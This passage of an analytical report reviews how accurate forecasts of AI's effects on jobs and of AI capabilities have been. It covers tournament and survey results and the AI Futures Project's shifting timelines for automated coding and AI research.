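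These companies sell AI, so predicting large effects may help them attract customers and investors. But frightening people about their jobs also invites regulation, and it's hard to say which effect is stronger. Executives' revisions are in one respect better evidence than their original predictions, because they have less to gain from admitting that AI has done less than expected.

### What has happened to employment so far

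Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market. He compared workers by how many of their tasks people use Anthropic's model Claude to automate, and found that unemployment had not risen more among those with the most such tasks than among those with the fewest. He also found no occupation in which Claude handled every task, and he didn't expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later.

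Lichtenberg presents this as a rebuttal of Amodei. It is evidence against the idea that AI is already replacing white-collar workers in large numbers, but it can't show whether a prediction about 2030 is right, and McCrory's forecast covers only one year.

Young workers may be an exception. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in the total number of people employed.

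These results can all be true. Statisticians usually classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had one doesn't raise the unemployment rate of any exposed occupation. A firm can also hire fewer beginners without shrinking. For example, a firm with 100 employees might normally lose ten a year and replace them with ten graduates. If it hires six graduates and four experienced people instead, it still employs 100 people, but four more graduates have to look for work elsewhere.

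It is harder to show that AI caused the gap. Companies may be hiring fewer beginners because of interest rates, or because they hired too many people after the pandemic, and both could affect jobs exposed to AI more than others. In October 2025, Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reported that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had stayed remarkably steady since the release of ChatGPT. Brookings' research review, *Research on AI and the labor market*, calls the evidence inconclusive and describes claims of harm to particular groups as premature.

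### What the early forecasts left out

Simon was wrong about what machines would be able to do. Hinton, Frey and Osborne, and the people who promised driverless cars were closer on that than on the other things that have to happen before people stop doing a job. AI has to handle all the important tasks reliably enough, regulators and insurers have to allow it, and demand must not grow so much that employers need just as many people as before.

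Suppose each of these four conditions has a 70% chance of being true by some date. If they were independent, the chance of all four being true would be only 24% (0.7 to the fourth power). The actual chance is probably higher because the conditions are linked, since a more reliable system is also easier to insure and license. But it can't be more than 70%, which is the estimate a forecaster would reach by looking only at the technology.

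Automation has been fast where the conditions are easy to meet. According to Works in Progress, machines make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. No licensed professional has to sign off on these decisions, each is largely independent of the others, and a wrongly deleted post rarely does the company much harm.

Rising demand is the least dependable of the obstacles. When a hospital in Vancouver switched from film to digital images in the early 2000s, its radiologists became 27% more productive at X-rays and 98% more productive at CT scans within a year. In the US, the number of scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. As a rough guide, if the whole country had matched the smaller productivity gain, it would have needed 26% more radiologists per insured patient (1.6/1.27), but with the larger gain it would have needed 19% fewer (1.6/1.98). No radiologists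 lost their jobs, but the outcome depended on whether the number of scans grew faster than productivity.

The economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune that spreadsheets freed accountants from routine calculation and let them move into advisory work. Spreadsheets also reduced the number of bookkeeping clerks, who did more of that calculation.

### Late predictions can still come true

A missed deadline shows that the forecaster got the date wrong, but the event may still be close. RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) suggests even of Simon that "maybe his mistake was only a matter of timing". The year Simon made his prediction, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a leading critic of AI, wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess. A program beat the world champion in 1997. Levy and Murnane's doubts about driving held up even less well. Simon's critics also made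 claims that went out of date, which is relevant when people cite him as a reason to ignore today's forecasts.

Some of the obstacles that delayed automation could disappear quickly. Waymo took eleven years to get from its first tests to public rides without a driver, but only five more to reach hundreds of thousands of rides a week. In radiology, the rule that a physician must do the final reading protects the whole profession, so changing it would expose all radiologists to automation at once. The narrow models of the past decade each answered a single question, while a general model that could read any scan, check the patient's history and draft the report would remove several obstacles together. Works in Progress acknowledges that a sharp rise in AI's abilities could change the outlook, and Herpfer explicitly excludes artificial general intelligence when he says most jobs are reasonably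 safe in the medium run.

The delays in radiology and driving may also be a poor guide to office work. A mistake in a slide presentation rarely puts anyone in danger, few office tasks legally require a licensed person, and a company can install new software much faster than it can build a fleet of cars. Radiology is a closer comparison for lawyers and accountants who sign their work, though not for many of their junior staff.

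Anyone who has to act on a forecast can lose by trusting it too early or too late. If hospitals had followed Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists, today's shortage would be much worse. But a US radiology residency takes five or six years, so a doctor who starts one in 2027 will finish in 2032 or 2033. If Hinton's advice turns out to be right in 2030, that doctor will finish training just as demand for radiologists falls.

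## How accurate have surveys and tournaments on AI capabilities been?

The best-known predictions about jobs were too early, but organised forecasts of AI test scores have more often been too low. Since 2022, researchers have scored forecasts from hundreds of people against results, so we can measure these errors and test some explanations for them.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy in earlier tournaments. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade each other, and the organisers rewarded accuracy. By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of the questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy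 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Four questions concerned tests of AI. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
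| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The olympiad result was the biggest surprise. With so little probability on 2025 or earlier, both groups' median dates lay beyond it.

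If the four results had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. But all four depended on language models getting better at reasoning, so they were closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

The forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 600,000 tonnes that year and superforecasters expected 320,000, but they removed 10,000. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and green technology, so their errors were smaller on AI but larger on green technology. The two groups were about equally accurate over all the scored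 questions.

Members of both groups typically didn't beat two very simple methods, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly, which suited these methods. Taking the median of everyone's answers made the forecasts much more accurate, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

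The institute also checked whether forecasters' accuracy was related to their views on long-term risks, such as the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Every correlation was close to zero, so we can't use these accuracy scores to decide whose long-term views to trust. Because the scores cover many subjects, though, the institute could have missed a link between accuracy about AI in particular and views on AI risk.

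### AI Digest's survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress in 2025. The 421 respondents came mostly through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. Most worked or studied in AI but had little experience, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their forecasts with what actually happened.

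| Question for the end of 2025 | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
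| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3 model, which the company announced while the survey was open.

The group did well on benchmarks. It was almost exactly right on two, too low on two and too high on one. It also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its cybersecurity risk rating from low to medium, and a 65% chance that it would do the same for model autonomy. Both happened. It gave only a 30% chance that the rating for biological, chemical and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, which also happened.

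The largest error was in the revenue forecast. Part of it came from the survey itself, because the $4.7 billion starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore explains roughly 40% of the error, and the rest came from revenue growing by a factor of 4.8 in one year instead of 3.4.

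About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On average, 77% of those ranges contained it, so these people judged their own uncertainty well. The worst result was again for revenue, where 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder forecasts on FrontierMath than those who expected them later, but they were no more accurate on the benchmarks overall. Someone who doubts that the tests measure the abilities that matter at work can expect scores to rise quickly and still think human-level machines are decades away, so a year of accurate benchmark forecasts doesn't settle how soon those machines will arrive.

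### AI researchers and two nearly identical questions

The most widely cited dates for human-level AI come from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) reports the first survey, which 352 researchers answered in 2016. The third, in October 2023, had 2,778 respondents who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the surveys' results.

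Some respondents gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to consider whether this would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gives each milestone a 50% chance of being reached.

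| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Gap in years | 77 | 104 | 69 |

If machines can do every task in bookkeeping better and more cheaply than people, it's hard to see what would stop them doing bookkeeping. Full automation of labor (FAOL) should therefore come at about the same time as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), or earlier. The survey software assigned respondents to the questions at random, so the gap between the two forecasts can't come from asking a more pessimistic group about occupations.

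Grace and colleagues don't know why the HLMI and FAOL forecasts differ, but they suggest several possible causes. People answering the HLMI question were told to assume that no major disruption would hold science back, but those answering the FAOL question weren't. Before giving a date for FAOL, people also had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Picturing a surgeon at work may make full automation seem further off than reading the words "every task" does. Some people may have considered adoption despite the instructions, or assumed that occupations involve physical work and tasks don't.

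A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and their answers put that point 17 years away. The other half gave the probability that it would arrive within 10, 20 or 40 years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away.

All this suggests that most researchers don't have a settled date in mind and work one out from whatever the question brings to mind. A headline like "AI researchers expect human-level AI in 2047" presents the answer to one wording as the profession's opinion. Changes between surveys are more informative, because the wording stayed almost the same. The HLMI date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier over the next year, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Even the wording that tends to produce later dates produced an earlier one in 2023 than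 the two wordings combined had in 2022.

But the shift looks smaller in the answers about specific tasks, such as folding laundry. Across the 32 tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the predicted dates moved earlier by an average of one year, and the dates for 11 tasks moved later. If researchers had really come to expect AI progress in general 13 years sooner, they would presumably have moved the task dates by more than a year.

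An older survey is another reason for caution. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 people working in AI when they expected HLMI. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). By 2016, the median date was two decades later, even though AI had progressed rapidly in between. The most likely reason is that Müller and Bostrom asked different people, including many who were already enthusiastic about human-level AI. Only 29 of their respondents were among the 100 most cited researchers in the field.

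The order of some task forecasts from 2023 already looks badly wrong. Researchers thought a robot that could wire a new house was 17 years away. They expected AI to take 22 years to produce proofs good enough for top mathematics journals, and 27 years, until around 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize Problem. When they named an occupation likely to be among the last that could be automated, they chose jobs in computing and mathematics more often than jobs in any other field.

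### How LEAP works

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025 to avoid some of these problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, made up of 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Participants answer five or six questions a month and explain their reasoning in writing. They will answer some questions again in later years, so the institute can track how their views change.

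Each question comes with rules for deciding the answer, and the institute pays prizes for accuracy using rules that reward honesty. The best known is the Brier score:

penalty = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose someone believes an event has a 60% chance. If they say so, their expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If they say 100% instead, it rises to 0.40. AI Impacts paid its respondents about $50 whatever they answered.

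LEAP still depends on who agrees to take part. People at leading AI companies made up 18% of those the Forecasting Research Institute invited but only 8% of those who answered the first survey. Giving their answers more weight didn't change the main results. In its summary of the first three surveys, the institute reports that economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts as groups, so profession doesn't explain the panel's wide disagreement.

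### LEAP's dates for AGI

In April and May 2026, panellists gave dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute defined it as an AI system on the market that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, judged by 2025 standards.
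- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert put the date at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. Including it moves the experts' median to the date when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. Taking the midpoint between the 50% and 75% dates puts that at about 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions.

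The definition is strict. An AI that beat nine out of ten lawyers, accountants and programmers would still not qualify if it fell short in one office occupation. The definition also leaves out physical work, which HLMI includes, so the 2050 date isn't directly comparable with AI Impacts' 2047.

The panel now expects AI to have a bigger impact than it expected in 2025. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most people's forecasts hardly moved, though 15% of participants raised theirs by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by that much. There is no earlier AGI date from the panel to compare with the new one, so these figures show a change only in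 expected impact.

### LEAP's first results

LEAP's short-term forecasts have mostly been too low so far.

| Question | Median expert | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, best score by the end of 2025 | 31% | 40.7% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), best score in 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
| 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

The FrontierMath error was small. The result was just inside the median expert's 25th to 75th percentile range of 23% to 41%. The forecast for the end of 2030 looks much worse. Experts expected a score of 75% on the benchmark's first three tiers by then, but QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on the revised fourth tier, which is harder than the first three.

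In the coding forecast from late 2025, experts expected a score of 33% only by 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached it soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together already solved three of them. Solving one more problem adds about seven points, so the size of the jump is very uncertain.

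The third question concerned METR's measure of how long a software task AI can finish 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest such task was 1.5 hours. Superforecasters expected 3.5 hours by the end of the year and the public expected 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. By September the 50% horizon, the length of task AI can finish half the time, had reached about 40 hours. If the 80% horizon was still about a fifth as long, as it was for Mythos Preview, it was close to eight hours. Experts had expected eight hours in 2030 and superforecasters in 2028.

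### The Riemann hypothesis

In August and September 2025, LEAP's panellists forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. The experts' median forecasts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. If the probability rises evenly from 2030 to 2040, it passes 50% in mid-2038.

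On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and was one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems. The proof is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

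The proof came 14 months after the survey closed. One result can't refute a forecast that gave it a 10% or 20% chance, but this one fits the pattern of the benchmark forecasts. It also counts heavily against the most doubtful tenth of the experts, who had given it no more than a 10% chance by 2040. In Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 people had answered a stricter question, which requires both independent work by the AI and a peer-reviewed paper. Their median date was December 2035.

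Under LEAP's rules, though, the experts may score well for 2027. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that the Clay institute accepts a solution only when at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians generally agree with it. On his reading, the proof can't count before late 2028, so he gave 2% for 2027, then 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. For the one problem solved earlier, the prize came seven years after publication. If that happens again, the answer for 2030 will also be no, and people who thought AI couldn't do this kind of mathematics will score better than those who thought it could.

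Human help seems unlikely to disqualify the proof. The rules require at least three of a panel's five mathematicians to agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the proof probably couldn't have been produced without it. Alpöge guided the approach but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

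In their written reasons, many of the panellists whose doubts proved wrong argued that language models only recombine known techniques, while these problems need new concepts. Some noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the problems in 25 years. Those who gave higher probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one within a year or a year and a half. People had good reason to discount such a claim from a company head, and the proof came from a different company and solved a different problem. But his claim was only a few months too early as a forecast of when AI would first help solve a Millennium Prize Problem.

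Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* describes an earlier sign that the full proof might be coming, a paper by an unreleased version of Claude that made progress on the distribution of primes. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the paper seemed to supply one.

### Why forecasters underestimated AI

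One common explanation is that forecasters rely too much on past rates of progress. LEAP's time-horizon forecast fits this well. The survey began 255 days before the end of 2026. In that time, a horizon of 1.5 hours would grow to 3.4 hours, the experts' median, if it doubled every seven months, as METR originally estimated. But METR had reported in January that the doubling time for models released since 2023 was 131 days, which would give 5.8 hours. The panellists may not have done this calculation, but their median matches a rate that was already out of date.

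On other questions, forecasters would have done better to give more weight to past rates of progress. Epoch AI's analyst thinks people underestimated scores on Cybench partly because they reasoned from the test's difficulty instead of extending the trend in scores. Some also expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest their models were dangerous. In the 2022 tournament, simple trend extension did at least as well as the forecasters. Past rates can therefore be useful, but relying on an old average is risky after progress has sped up.

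New training methods explain part of the error. The 2022 forecasters hadn't seen ChatGPT or models trained to reason at length before answering. AI Digest's survey provides a rough test, because o3, one of these reasoning models, appeared while the survey was open. Before o3, the median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual result, and afterwards it was about 10% above. However, LEAP's panellists knew about reasoning models and still underestimated progress.

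Unforeseen spending is harder to assess. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* called the 2022 superforecasters' predictions about computing power "very wrong" and cited this as one reason to give little weight to their AI dates. But an earlier review of Metaculus forecasts found that people had underestimated benchmark scores while overestimating computing power. If models did better than expected with less computing power than expected, extra spending can't be the reason, and better methods are a more likely explanation.

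Ambiguous questions have caused trouble even at LEAP. In its first survey, panellists predicted what share of the panel would describe AI progress by 2030 as "rapid", and the average answer was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then revised its report after readers objected, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*. But someone could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. Mayland warns that a badly defined question can lead to "100 people forecasting 100 different questions". Ambiguity may well explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, but it can't explain much of the error on benchmarks, where the answer is a published score.

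Finally, the scored questions may exaggerate the error. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers by 2025, and some kinds of question can be answered early only if the forecasters were too cautious. If AI hadn't yet won gold at the olympiad, for example, that question would still be open and wouldn't be counted as a success for the forecasters who gave late dates. The same is true of the Millennium Prize forecast for 2040.

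Questions about a score on a fixed date don't have this problem, because they get an answer whether the score is high or low. Without the olympiad, the average probability that superforecasters gave to the AI results in the tournament rises from 9.7% to 12.2%, and the experts' average rises from 24.6% to 30%. Both are still low, so selection explains only a little of that error. AI Digest's questions all had the same deadline, and its respondents' errors on benchmarks were smaller, with some forecasts too high and others too low. But these respondents were unusually confident in fast progress, so their results don't show that a typical expert would have done as well.

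## Why did the AI 2027 forecasters move their dates later and then earlier?

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has made four main revisions to its forecasts since April 2025 and explained each one. The forecasts concern work inside a leading AI company, starting with coding, because the group thinks automating AI research would speed up progress everywhere else. Its best-known milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table gives median dates for this milestone unless otherwise noted.

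| Published | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Main reason for the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | 2028 (AGI) | 2030 (superhuman coder) | |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | A new model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | New measurements |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods |
| November 2026 | 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) | 2027 (superhuman AI researcher) | A study of Anthropic by METR |

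### The scenario and its authors' medians

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which one company goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. They later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecaster's most likely year and median can easily differ. Someone might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think the event will probably happen after 2028.

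Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, they kept the earlier year partly because changing it would have been annoying. Others on the team had medians as late as the early 2030s, and the post suggests reading the scenario as a fast case, with about a one in five chance of things going at least that fast.

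Many readers took 2027 as the forecast. When the December dates came out, a reader on the AI Futures Project's site described a four-year delay, from 2027 to 2031, and had lost some trust in the group. But Lifland's own date had moved by a little over two years.

### The three stages of the model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced the simulation behind the December dates. It divides the automation of AI research into three stages:

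1. AI automates coding. The model extends METR's time horizon until it reaches a length that the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder would need. It adjusts for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI speeding up its own development, and for doublings that may get quicker or slower.
2. AI automates research taste, meaning the judgement to choose good experiments and learn from them. This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which would make the company's human researchers unnecessary.
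3. AI improves AI. Better researchers build better AI researchers, though good ideas also get harder to find.

Research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, matters more as coding gets easier, because even a company with unlimited programmers can run only as many experiments as it has the computing power for.

In the third stage, progress speeds up if AI researchers' productivity grows faster than the amount of research needed for each doubling of AI ability, and slows down if it grows more slowly. Suppose each doubling makes researchers twice as productive. If the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much research, it will arrive in three-quarters of the time. If it takes three times as much, it will need 1.5 times as long, and the feedback will die out unless the company gets more computing power. In December, Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an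 Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance within three.

### Why the dates moved later in December 2025

The forecasters' old model, with median settings, gave 2027 or 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder. The new model gave 2032. They said most of the difference came from better modelling of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. If partial automation speeds up research less, full automation arrives later. New evidence about AI accounted for less of the difference.

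The original model depended heavily on an assumption that the forecasters later rejected. Lifland had partly allowed for this. The model gave him December 2028, but he distrusted it and forecast 2030. With his settings, the new model gave late 2030. He again chose a later date, mid-2032, in case the model had unknown mistakes or AI companies ran short of training data.

Kokotajlo felt that the Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away, but he mostly relied on the model and moved his forecast to late 2029.

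### Why they moved earlier in April 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's forecast to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030. Lifland's had been early 2032 after a small revision. METR had enlarged its set of tasks, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had kept up the fast trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5.

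Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years of human work to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

A rough calculation can separate the effect of faster doubling from that of the lower requirement. In April the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The old requirement of three working years, or 6,000 hours, is 12 doublings away, which takes 66 months at the old rate. The new requirement of one working year is 10.4 doublings away, which takes 42 months at Kokotajlo's new rate. Faster doubling accounts for 16 to 18 of the 24 months saved, depending on which change is counted first, and the lower requirement accounts for the rest. The full model gives earlier dates because it includes accelerating progress, but most of the shift seems to have come from data showing faster doubling.

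### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

A weakness of the April method is that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough. Kokotajlo said one year, while Lifland had earlier said about 125 years. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other methods.

One method uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of many benchmarks. The forecasters extend that relationship to the revenue they think a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. This revenue threshold is again a guess. If revenue grows sixfold a year, a threshold ten times higher makes the forecast date 15 months later.

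They prefer the third method, which uses coding uplift. At an uplift of 1, AI doesn't speed programmers up at all, so the useful gain is the uplift minus one. They assume that this gain grows exponentially:

months to wait = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the gain, which is the uplift minus 1. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. The table shows the results for other values.

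| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Wait | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 42 months | Early 2030 |
| 1.2 | 10 months | 20 | 66 months | Early 2032 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 9 months | May 2027 |

The 1.2 is the upper figure from METR's trial with developers, which METR thinks was biased downwards. Starting from 1.2 adds a year, and doubling the doubling time adds 21 months. The last row uses figures from Anthropic's staff surveys almost unchanged. People who agree completely on the method can still make forecasts nearly five years apart.

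Kokotajlo was struck by how closely his three methods agreed. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he chose the inputs for all of them. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing them, but they acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

In August their median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo and Lifland were only five months apart on when the chance of its arrival would reach 10% (January and June 2027), but 40 years apart on when it would reach 90% (2030 and 2070).

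### How far staff surveys can support these dates

In Anthropic's surveys, reported coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain above 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the later answers were based on Mythos Preview, a model unusually far ahead of the trend. Kokotajlo used five months out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

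Staff probably exaggerate their gains from AI, as developers did in METR's trial. The forecasters reply that this affects the growth rate only if the exaggeration is growing. If the true gain was always a third of the reported one, it would still have grown twelvefold. Kokotajlo's starting value of 2 already assumes that the true gain is a third of what staff reported, so the reply works if the bias is stable. But the bias may grow, because enthusiasm for a new model can grow faster than its usefulness.

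METR (2026) had already criticised the earlier survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's own survey of technical workers, mentioned earlier, suggests slower growth. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. The gain over working without AI therefore doubled about every seven months in the year to March 2026, but would take 20 months to double at the rate they expected for the following year. With a 20-month doubling time, Kokotajlo's calculation gives late 2033. However, these answers concern the value of all their work, and workers may be poor at forecasting how much their own tools will help.

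Kwa (2026) tried to avoid relying on opinions by starting from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If that code is as good and concise as before, the uplift for researchers is above 2 in every economic model Kwa tried. But AI often writes more code than a job needs, and others at METR disagree with Kwa.

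By October 2026, Anthropic staff were reporting in informal polls that AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, calculates that even with a sevenfold speed-up, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models, and he doubts its researchers would accept that trade. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and their median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep current models rather than go back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of only 1.3 times, but this is relative to an older AI model, so the speed-up over working with no AI must be larger.

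### November 2026

In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), every forecaster on the team expected one in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

The biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the roughly twofold acceleration mentioned earlier. METR spent 11 weeks on the study and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or a speedup of about 1.7 times. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the AI Futures Project's August model had put the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November at less than 4%.

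| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

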